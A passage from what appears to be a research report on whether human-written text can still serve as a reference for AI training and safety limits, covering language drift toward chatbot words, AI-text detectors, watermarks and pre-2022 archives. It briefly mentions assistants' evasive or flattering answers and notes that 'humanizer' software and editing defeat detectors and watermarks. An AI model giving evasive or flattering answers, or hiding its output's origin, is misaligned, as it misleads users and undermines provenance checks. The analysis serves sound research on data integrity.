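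This is good evidence that the change began with ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that all of it came from spontaneous speech. An episode counted if the word appeared anywhere in it, but the classifier judged only 12.5 minutes from the middle, so a host who read out an introduction drafted with ChatGPT could still have added to the rise.

### A smaller comparison with synonyms

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after 2022 and listened to a sample episode to check that the talk was unscripted. On average, 20 words typical of AI text became about 23% more common. For comparison, 87 synonyms of such words rose by about 3%, a change small enough to be chance.

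The results for single words are mixed. Fourteen words became more common, five of them significantly, while "realm" and "crucial" fell significantly. "Delve" went from about 31 occurrences to 50, which is too few to rule out chance. "Align" may have risen partly because people were talking about aligning AI systems with human values.

Lex Fridman's podcast supplied 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% afterwards, because its later episodes were longer. Some of the overall rise could therefore reflect how he and his guests speak.

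Anderson and colleagues do not settle on a cause. Many of the words were already becoming more common in writing before 2022, and comparing two periods cannot separate that trend from any influence of chatbots. Chatbots may have learned words that were coming into fashion and then spread them further.

### Can a chatbot change how someone speaks?

Yakura and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 496 people. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". The researchers chose the synonym at random, so earlier trends in language could not explain the results.

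When participants described the pictures aloud, they used a given word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 17% if the chatbot had used its synonym. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures for an imagined human player, and the figures were 58% and 23%. Only 3% of participants had noticed the chatbot's choice of words.

People also pick up words from each other in conversation to a similar extent. The experiment shows that a chatbot can have the same effect without the person noticing, but it lasted only one session, so it can't show whether the participants were still saying "mug" a month later.

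### The little evidence on unassisted writing

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) studied 211 undergraduates. In the first session, the students had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. The researchers let a randomly chosen group use AI and forbade the rest. A detector flagged 22 percentage points more of the AI group's text than of the other group's. A week later, all the students wrote another essay on the same topic without aids, and the difference had disappeared.

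So one session with AI did not leave a style the detector could recognise, though years of use still might. Many students in both groups had presumably used chatbots before, and any influence they shared would not show up as a difference between the groups. The detector may also miss smaller changes. Graders rated the AI group's unaided essays somewhat higher, particularly for use of evidence, style and clarity.

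Studies of AI-assisted writing give only a hint that people are starting to write like AI without its help. For example, *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that topics suggested by an AI also appeared in passages that participants typed themselves.

### Words that people avoid

Once a word becomes known as a sign of AI, some people stop using it. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) counted words in the abstracts of 1.3 million papers posted on arXiv between 2018 and 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" had become much more common, but their use began to fall in April 2024, just after several studies had named such words as signs of ChatGPT. Use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours but attracts little suspicion, kept rising.

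Some of these abstracts were written with AI help, so their authors may have edited out the chatbot's words. *Beyond Via* (2026) points out that newer models also use these words less. Yakura and colleagues found that editing by GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds of "delve" appearing in an abstract by about 380. Editing by GPT-4o multiplied them by 40, and editing by GPT-5, which uses the word less than people do, by 0.7. Geng and Trotta doubt that new models started the decline, because GPT-4o came out only in May 2024 and its effect on published abstracts would have taken longer to appear.

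The podcasts support this view to some extent. If chatbots had merely stopped supplying "delve", speakers should have gradually returned to their old habits, but their use of the word fell below the level expected without ChatGPT. In the sample drawn regardless of category, it fell far more than it had ever risen. However, estimates of that expected level become less reliable with each year after ChatGPT's release.

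People also avoid words associated with AI inconsistently. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common in podcasts. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) asked people to edit AI drafts into their personal style and found that they did not often remove words typical of AI. They may not have known about the association, or the words may have seemed natural to them.

Some people go further and change prose they wrote themselves. Mint's *Now we’re all starting to talk like AI chatbots too* describes a recruiter who edits his messages so they sound less like AI. Chatbots still influence his messages, even though the edits make them less like a chatbot's.

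### When the model and the people both move

A model can look closer to people because people have started writing more like it, as with the evasive phrase in the first section. The following illustration uses invented rates to show how large this effect could be. It extends the earlier calculation of a shifted base model by letting people's writing shift too.

Let h be people's average sentence length and m the current base model's. In each generation:

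1. AI systems publish text with an average of m + b.
2. The next base model learns from a mixture with AI share α, so its average becomes (1 − α)h + α(m + b).
3. Meanwhile, people move a fraction λ of the way towards the AI text, so their average becomes h + λ(m + b − h).

Subtracting the new human average from the new model average gives

new gap = (α − λ) × (old gap + b)

The gap stops changing when it reaches

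(α − λ)b / (1 − α + λ)

From then on, people and model both move by

λb / (1 − α + λ)

in every generation. The table uses an AI share of 24% and starts with the model and people at the same point.

| Fraction λ that people move | Final gap between model and present-day people | Final movement per generation | Model's distance from the original people after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32b | 0 | 0.32b |
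| 0.05 | 0.23b | 0.06b | 0.84b |
| 0.24 | 0 | 0.24b | 2.40b |
| −0.05 (people move away) | 0.41b | −0.07b | −0.27b |

With λ = 0.05, the model would be more than twice as far from the original human average as it would have been if people had never changed. But a developer who surveyed present-day people would find a gap of 0.23b instead of 0.32b, and might conclude that the model had become more human-like. If people moved at a rate equal to the AI share, the developer would find no gap, however far people and the model had moved.

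The movement never ends because AI text is assumed to always stay b ahead of the latest base model. If assistants kept one fixed style, people would gradually approach it and then stop, and the gap would eventually vanish.

The smaller gap depends largely on timing. In this calculation, each base model learns from text that people wrote before their latest change. If it learned from text they wrote afterwards, the gap for λ = 0.05 would settle at 0.30b, barely smaller than if people's writing never changed, although their writing would still shift by about 0.06b per generation. The calculation also assumes that developers train only on the newest text. Including older text would make the model lag further behind changes in people's writing.

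Nobody has measured λ, and the podcast results don't supply a value. Podcasters' use of "delve" rose by 44%, while GPT-3.5 multiplied the word's odds of appearing in abstracts by 380. The podcasters' increase was therefore about 0.1% of GPT-3.5's on an ordinary scale, but 6% on a logarithmic one. It later reversed.

A change of this size would have little effect on a safety limit. If a behaviour becomes 44% more common in the reference, the KL divergence an AI needs to show it every time falls by 0.36 nats (ln 1.44). In the previous section's example of a rare harmful behaviour, mixing AI text into the corpus lowered the KL divergence needed by 5.5 nats.

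### Is this just ordinary language change?

Language has always changed, and new technology has often played a part. Anderson and colleagues compare the recent shifts with the spread of "touch base", "dude" and "awesome" in the 2000s. A human reference that kept up with such changes would stay accurate, whatever caused them.

Human text would lose its independence as a reference only through changes that came from AI systems. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) therefore separate change caused by machines from change that would have happened anyway. They also point out that AI text can alter people's language even if no developer trains a model on it. Estimating how much of the change machines caused requires some idea of what people would have said without them. Yakura and colleagues could estimate this for single words over a year or two, but it would be much harder for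 a whole way of writing.

Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent external anchor for models. This is a reasonable warning about the future, since hundreds of millions of people talk to a few AI systems, and a habit those systems share can spread further than one that starts with an ordinary speaker. But the conclusion goes beyond the current evidence, which covers a few dozen words, mostly among English-speaking podcasters. Even in scientific papers, where many authors use AI directly, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that AI had affected only slightly more than a thousand words. None of the podcast studies measured whether people have adopted assistants' evasive answers or flattery, which would matter more for a safety limit than vocabulary does.

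People's resistance to AI phrasing limits the drift, but their language still depends on AI text. In the last row of the table, people move away from AI text, and the gap grows to 0.41b even though the model is following them. Resistance also works only against habits people notice, and 97% of participants in the picture game did not notice the chatbot's choice of words.

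## Can AI text be found and removed?

Detectors can now find most English text written entirely by AI, and the best ones almost never flag ordinary English prose by people. They do worse on other languages and on disguised text, so a filtered corpus still contains some AI writing. Filtering also removes the human writing that most resembles AI writing, which changes the human text left as a reference. Marks that AI systems add to their output could help avoid some of these errors, but only for text that carries the marks.

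### How detectors work

Some detectors are classifiers, made by training a language model on many texts labelled as human or AI to predict the label. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, credit Pangram's accuracy to two techniques. They paired human texts with "mirrors", which are AI texts on the same subject, so that the classifier had to learn differences in writing rather than topic. They also searched large collections of human text for documents the classifier wrongly flagged as AI, and trained it further on those. GPTZero, another commercial classifier, goes through a document sentence by sentence, according to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025).

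Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It relies on the fact that language models usually find AI text more predictable than human text. Predictability alone can mislead, because text on a strange subject surprises a model whoever wrote it. Binoculars therefore compares two similar models:

score = log-perplexity of the text / log-cross-perplexity

The numerator measures how improbable the actual words are under one model. The denominator measures how improbable one model's predicted words are under the other, which shows how unpredictable the context is. If the numerator is 2.4 nats per token and the denominator is 3.0, the score is 0.8. A low score suggests AI text.

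A developer can also ask a general-purpose model who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) put this question to 72 models, showing them one document at a time. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

### How often detectors are wrong

Detection errors are now rare on clean English prose. Desai and colleagues ran ten models on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial classifier Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram 4.1 flagged none and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. The researchers excluded non-English text and messy web pages, such as machine-translated spam, from this count. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer.

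Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on harder material, and the table shows how much AI text each one caught. The two approximate figures are calculated from counts in the paper.

| AI text | Open Pangram | Binoculars | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, entirely by AI | 72% | 73% | about 87% |
| Other languages, entirely by AI | 36% | 15% | 71% |
| English, by people and AI together | 94% | 34% | about 93% |

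Models from around 2023 wrote most of the texts in the first two rows, so the detectors may do better or worse on text from current models.

False positives also vary with the kind of page. The next table shows the mistakes on English pages from before 2022.

| Human pages | Open Pangram flags | Binoculars flags |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
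| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900 to 1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

The overall rates are well above the 1% that Visokay and colleagues aimed for. Open Pangram's mistakes cluster on particular sites, which suggests that page templates trigger some of them.

A detector's false positive rate also depends on the threshold for counting a text as AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". When the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels and less confident results, its false positives became about ten times as common.

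Detection rates also vary with subject and editing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 2.1% of chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025, though part of that gap may reflect real differences in AI use. When the researchers had AI lightly edit abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged 64% of the results. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on how one defines human text. After the researchers ran AI rewrites through a "humanizer", software that makes AI text look human, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of them.

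Detectors with similar error rates can still disagree about individual pages. Pew Research Center ran 62,370 web pages through Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 3.3, which agreed on 96% of them. But because people wrote most of those pages, chance alone would produce about 90% agreement, as implied by the reported kappa of 0.61 (a measure of agreement beyond chance). If the detectors flagged similar shares, both flagged only about half of the pages that either one flagged. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles. Of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI, GPTZero labelled 108 human. It flagged 10 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled human.

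### Writers using a second language

People who write in a second language may rely on common words and standard phrases, which can make their text look like a model's. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that Pangram 3.3, released in May 2026, wrongly flags less non-native English as AI-generated than earlier versions did. This suggests earlier versions had a problem with non-native English, but it does not show that the error rate now matches the rate for native writers.

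Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language as AI-generated, while Binoculars flagged only 2.8%. Some of these pages may have had only a menu or footer in a second language, so these figures do not measure errors on second-language writers. Still, a developer who filtered with Open Pangram would lose more than a quarter of the human pages of this kind.

### Is there a limit to detection?

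Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text. TV is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if AI systems and people are equally likely to write any given text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

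The texts that a detector flags are one such set, which gives

sensitivity ≤ false-positive rate + TV

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Averaging the inequality over all false-positive rates, with sensitivity capped at 100%, gives the bound

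AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The best possible AUROC is therefore 0.595 when TV is 0.1, 0.875 when it is 0.5, and 0.995 when it is 0.9.

Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text was falling as models improved, and expected detection to become harder. Three years later, the best detectors still work well on English benchmarks. Catching 97% of AI text while flagging only 0.01% of human text requires a TV of at least 0.97, so the AI and human texts that Desai and colleagues used must be almost completely separable. Post-training probably contributes by making assistants' writing less like human text.

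The bound also looks less severe when a detector has more text to work with. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) proves that if the two distributions differ at all, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. Suppose an AI system uses some phrase in 30% of its texts and people use it in 10%. One text is weak evidence, but given 100 independent texts from one source, a rule that flags the source if at least 20 contain the phrase would catch about 99% of AI sources and wrongly flag about 0.2% of human ones.

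Combining texts helps detection only if they share a source. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a review, suggests joining separate posts by the same author when each is too short to judge. A developer could similarly judge a whole website at once, but would then misjudge some pages on any site that publishes both human and AI text. If a single page has no known author, there are no other samples to combine it with.

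### What a filter leaves behind

If a developer removes every document that a detector flags, the earlier formula for quality filters gives the remaining AI share. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter keeps 10% of the AI documents and 99% of the human ones, so an AI share of 24% falls to 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.7524), or 3.1%. The table adds other sensitivities and shows how filtering affects the rare harmful behaviour from the section on safety limits, which appears in one in a million human documents and one in 1,000 AI documents. The table assumes that the remaining AI text is typical of AI text.

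| Sensitivity | AI share left | Frequency of the behaviour, relative to human text |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 24% | 240 times |
| 36% | 17% | 171 times |
| 70% | 8.7% | 88 times |
| 90% | 3.1% | 32 times |
| 97% | 0.9% | 10 times |

Filtering therefore helps a great deal but does not restore the human rate. The detector would have to catch about 99.7% of the AI text to keep the behaviour below twice that rate.

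Removing a page only when two detectors both flag it saves more human text than removing it when either does, but leaves more AI text. On the English benchmark of Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged 58% of the AI texts, and at least one of them flagged 87%. On old English-only web pages, their mistakes were almost unrelated, so both would flag about 0.1% of human pages and at least one would flag about 7%. A developer who removed only the pages that both flagged would be left with an AI share of about 12%, compared with about 4% after removing every page that either flagged.

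### Which texts survive

A filter for AI text misses the AI text that is most like human text and removes the human text that is most like AI text.

The evasive phrase from the first section appears in 1% of people's answers and 30% of an assistant's. Suppose a detector filters 10,000 answers, 24% of them AI-generated. It catches 90% of the AI answers, wrongly flags 1% of the human ones, and is especially likely to flag answers that contain the phrase. The counts after filtering are invented to fit those rates.

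| Answers | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Human, with the phrase | 76 | 38 |
| Human, without it | 7,524 | 7,486 |
| AI, with the phrase | 720 | 36 |
| AI, without it | 1,680 | 204 |

Filtering reduces the share of answers containing the phrase from 8% to 0.95%, almost exactly the human rate. But it also removes half of the human uses, and AI wrote nearly half of those that remain, so a developer who checked only the phrase's frequency would wrongly think that the filter had recovered human behaviour. If the assistant uses the phrase to avoid different questions than people do, a base model will learn a mixture of the two habits.

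Without the surviving AI answers, the phrase would be half as common in the reference as it is among people. A safety limit based on such a reference would penalise a model too heavily for something people do. Penalising too heavily is usually safer than penalising too lightly, but it could make a model avoid plain, formal or second-language English because a detector mistook it for AI writing.

Harmful behaviour can leave no trace in a text's style. If a detector responds only to wording, the AI text it misses may contain bad advice as often as the AI text it catches. The missed text may contain bad advice more often if people with something to hide are more likely to use a humanizer.

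### Experiments that filter before training

Drayson and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, used a detector to protect models trained on a mixture of human and AI text. They used its predictions to resample the data, giving more weight to likely human text rather than simply deleting suspicious documents. For example, if a sampler chose each human document nine times as often as each AI document, an AI share of 50% would fall to 10%.

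This method prevented collapse in both models tested, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, with every way of generating text that was tried. When the pool held equal amounts of human and AI text, it produced better models than training on the human text alone. These results are encouraging for developers who want capable models, but they are weaker evidence that detection preserves a human reference, because a model can benefit from the remaining AI text and still become less like people.

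A developer could also judge a whole corpus before deciding whether to train on it. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, proposed a score for this, based on three features:

- the variety of words
- how quickly the frequency of word sequences falls from common ones to rare ones
- how much three small language models disagree about the text's predictability

The score measures how far these features are from their values in known human text, adjusting for how they normally vary together. It requires a clean sample of human text but no examples of AI text.

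These measures can wrongly flag repetitive human writing as contaminated. A simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean samples flagged 21% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical ones. Setting the threshold on separate clean documents from the same field brought the rate to between 4% and 7% in all six fields. But most of these "human" samples came from templates, so the rates may differ on real contracts or medical notes.

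Myakala and colleagues then tested whether removing suspicious text improves a model. They mixed statements of eight invented facts into a small corpus that was 70% AI or template text, removed the most suspicious parts, and trained a small model on the rest. When nothing was removed, the model recalled all or nearly all of the facts, so there was no damage to repair. When 75% of the corpus was removed, it recalled only six facts with one kind of contamination and five with the other, because the filter had deleted some of the statements too. The researchers attribute the lack of benefit to their test's design. They have not yet tried the score on text from repeated rounds of training or compared it with detectors such as Binoculars.

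### Filtering a full-size corpus

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes an attempt to keep AI text out of a large model's training data. Microsoft AI trained the base model, MAI-Base-1, on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed text and code. It added no synthetic text, and used language models to select passages from web pages but never to rewrite them. It said it wanted the model to learn from human knowledge rather than from imitations of other models.

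To remove AI text from the web data, the team scored pages with its own detector, checked the results by hand, and dropped whole domains that contained a lot of AI text. Judging whole domains should be more reliable than judging single pages because the detector has more samples, but this approach misses AI pages on sites that are mostly human-written. If a third of all AI pages were on domains where AI wrote 90% of the content, removing those domains would lower an AI share of 24% only to about 18%.

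AI text is especially hard to find and remove on small sites. Visokay and colleagues found that the two lowest-ranked tiers, where AI text is most common, contain 99% of domains, typically with 9 to 28 pages each. Nobody could inspect more than a tiny fraction of these domains by hand.

Cost may explain why developers don't use the best detectors on every page. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1. At those prices, checking the 7.4 billion English pages that remained in Microsoft's general web data after quality filtering would cost about $200 million with GPT-6.1 Sol or $2.8 billion with Pangram 4.1, if the pages were about as long as those documents.

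Web text also made up only 15% of the tokens in MAI-Base-1's main training run, while code made up 55%. The team filtered out code files that software tools generate automatically, but it doesn't mention an AI detector among its code filters. The GitHub data runs to June 2025, when many programmers were already using AI. *MAI-Thinking-1* gives no error rate for the web detector and no estimate of how much AI text remains, so it shows that a developer can build a large model this way, but not how much of the resulting reference is human-written.

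### Marking text when a model writes it

A watermark lets a detector identify AI text without guessing from its style. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine how the vocabulary is split in half before each new token, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. Unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 of them, and the chance of it containing 130 or more is less than one in 50,000.

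Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a watermark can raise TV, and therefore the bound on detection, even if the model otherwise writes exactly like people. But editing weakens the signal. If someone rewrites half of the marked text, the expected count falls to about 115 or lower, and about one unmarked text in 50 would reach 115 by chance. Short marked texts are also hard to detect because their signal is weak.

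Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, gives providers of systems on the market by that date a few more months to comply. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied.

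Even full compliance would not make a corpus easy to clean. The duty does not cover AI text published before it took effect, or systems not offered in the EU. People who run an open model on their own computers can switch a watermark off, and a mark stored in a file's metadata disappears when someone copies the text into a web page. A developer also needs access to each provider's detection tool, because a watermark cannot be detected without the right key. An unmarked page was not necessarily written by a person, since it could also come from an exempt editing tool or a system whose provider ignores the rules.

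## Can clean human text be kept from before 2022 or collected anew?

Archives from before 2022 contain enough human text to train a base model, but they don't cover later events or how people deal with capable AI systems. New text that people write under supervision could fill some of these gaps. Collecting enough of it for pretraining would cost far too much, but checking a model takes much less text than training one.

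### The comparison with old steel

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares davinci-002, an older base model from OpenAI, with steel made before nuclear tests began in 1945. The tests released radioactive particles into the air, and steelmaking uses large amounts of air or oxygen, so newer steel contained traces of the particles. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel. The paper calls davinci-002 relatively clean because nobody can rule out that newer base models, such as Llama and Mistral, learned from the output of other models.

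Text differs from steel in two ways. It can be copied without limit, so every developer could use the same archive, but it also gradually goes out of date.

Some researchers already use older text as a human reference. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a searchable collection of about 600 billion tokens from 14 sources, including scientific papers, news, Reddit and student essays. The collection excludes text from after December 2022 wherever the sources allow. Larger collections are possible, since Meta trained its first Llama models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens gathered before ChatGPT's release.

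### Why wordfreq stopped

Robyn Speer's wordfreq dataset recorded how often people used words in more than 40 languages. According to 404 Media, it drew on Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, websites, Twitter and Reddit. Speer stopped updating it in 2024. *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down* reports that she doubts "anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language used by humans". The web had always contained spam, but it used to be easier to recognise and filter out.

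In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer also gives reasons other than contamination. She objects that language research now depends on closed data controlled by OpenAI and Google. She also writes that people have become wary of anyone who collects text, because the collectors are usually training generative AI, and she did not want to help them or have her work confused with theirs.

Her statement about post-2021 language is too strong for spoken English, since the podcast studies in an earlier section measured changes in vocabulary up to 2026. It is more plausible for many of wordfreq's other languages, where detectors miss much more AI text. Her point about access also matters, because if site owners block all crawlers, new archives will contain less human text even with better detectors.

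### How clean is old text?

Web crawls from before 2022 contain very little text from language models, but they do contain machine translations and automatically generated spam. These make the crawls a less accurate reference for human writing. The reference still doesn't depend on today's assistants, though, so it could show how far they have moved from it.

The date when someone copied a page is more reliable than the date printed on it. A crawler's copy from 2019 cannot contain later edits, but the page's owner may since have rewritten the live version with AI and left the old date in place.

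Collections of old books can also contain later text. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in its 1960 edition, and notes that library catalogues sometimes list the wrong date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from their historical texts. They mention another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

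Software also has to turn scanned pages into text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) found in *Introducing talkie* that models trained on the output of conventional scanning software performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts, so using AI to clean up an archive can contaminate it.

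### Models trained only on old text

Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. When they released it in April 2026, it was the largest such "vintage" model they knew of. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They compared several vintage models with two modern ones on multiple-choice tests, where guessing gets about 25% right.

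| Base model | Parameters | Period of text | Easy science questions | Choosing a sensible continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1.22 billion | 1800–1875 | 30.3% | 25.9% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1837–1899 | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | up to 1900 | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1700–1913 | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | up to 1930 | 55.8% | 49.8% |
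| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | up to 2019 | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | up to 2025 | 77.4% | 65.9% |

Talkie slightly outperforms a much smaller model from 2019 and falls far short of Qwen3-4B. These models differ in more than the age of their text, so Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on FineWeb, with the same design and the same amount of computation. The twin did better overall, but the two were similar on basic language understanding and numeracy. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

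Despite filtering, talkie's output includes facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks are easy to notice because the facts have dates, but AI phrasing that leaked into a pre-2022 corpus would be harder to spot.

Post-training can also reintroduce modern text. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in lists after this training. Luo and colleagues accepted an example answer only if its words came from a historical passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the", but Claude wrote the instructions for their first 1,000 examples. Developers can avoid post-training by using the base model directly, but most anchors today are instruction-tuned.

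Asking a modern model to write like someone from the past is no substitute for text written at the time. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting did not produce convincing period text, and that readers could still distinguish a fine-tuned model's writing from authentic text. Prose from 2019 may be easier to imitate than prose from 1914, but the study did not test this.

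More recent cut-off dates would suit a human reference better. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a series of models with yearly cut-offs and compares them with two similar series, ChronoGPT and PIT. Researchers developed such models mainly for finance, where a model that has read about a market crash cannot be fairly tested on predicting it. Luo and colleagues report that existing series have cut-offs from 2000 to 2024, with about 100 billion training tokens per year and at most 4 billion parameters.

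Comparing the 2021 and 2024 models of one series on new human writing would come close to the test proposed earlier for the effect of newer crawls. But the models are small, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that a date limit reduces performance.

### What a frozen reference loses

When asked about the year 2026, talkie described steamships that take ten days between London and New York. It also called a second world war unlikely, according to The Decoder. Its values are also dated. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* likens it to a well-read gentleman of the imperial era who is full of bad ideas. A safety limit tied to such a model would penalise a system for departing from those ideas. A corpus that ends in 2021 is much closer to current norms, but the gap grows every year.

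Archives also leave people out. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library collections. Only 0.07% comes from records of trials at the Old Bailey, a London court, which preserve some ordinary people's speech. Hackaday's *Living In The (LLM) Past* (2026) points out that documents surviving from the 1800s tend to omit everyday trivia, and one reader commented that many diaries by ordinary women are sitting in attics and haven't been digitised. The web of 2021 covers many more people, but it contains few of their private conversations and little from people who seldom write online.

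A corpus with a cut-off date includes text from long before that date, not just from around it, as Digital Humanities Now's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) notes about talkie. The model therefore learns an average of what counted as normal behaviour over many decades.

Text from before 2022 contains stories about AI but hardly any examples of people working with a capable assistant. For AI safety, this is the most serious gap, because training on that text could not teach a model how often people check an AI agent's work, give it a password or tell it to stop.

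A frozen reference can also raise false alarms. Suppose people now mention asking a chatbot in 10% of their answers to some question, but the rate in the old reference is 1 in 100,000. A model that matches present-day people exactly would diverge from the reference by about 0.83 nats. That is slightly more than the evasive assistant in the first section, although nothing is wrong with this model's behaviour.

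### How often paid writers use AI

Developers could keep a reference current by paying people to write new text, but some of those people use AI. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They trained a classifier on summaries people wrote for the same task before ChatGPT and on summaries ChatGPT wrote. It labelled between 33% and 46% of the 46 new summaries as AI text, depending on the threshold. Keystroke records supported the result, since workers typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human.

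The following month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They again estimated that about a third of workers used AI. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine conditions to see what would reduce AI use.

| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
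|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Asked not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with an obstacle therefore cut AI use by a little over 40%, but the human summaries of workers told not to use AI kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers with nearly conclusive signs of AI use, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page, admitted it.

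In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a more typical task in mid-2025, a short survey about drones and privacy. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in other text, pasted something for every open question, or said they had used AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

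The lower figure on Prolific does not show that AI use has fallen since 2023, because it represents only four people, and giving an opinion about drones takes less effort than summarising a medical abstract. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, they flagged none of them, but the difference could be due to chance. With copy and paste disabled on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

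Many more survey participants may have used AI at some time than use it in any one survey. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on one platform said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Researchers do not always notice AI-generated answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had paid for free-text answers reported seeing AI-generated ones, and more experienced researchers reported them more often.

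The newest study suggests that the problem is less common. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) conclude that a small number of people account for much of the AI use, and that researchers routinely approve their work. If so, excluding a few accounts would remove much of the AI text, but approval ratings would not identify those accounts. Xu and Malkin required an approval rate above 98% on both platforms and still flagged most of their Mechanical Turk participants.

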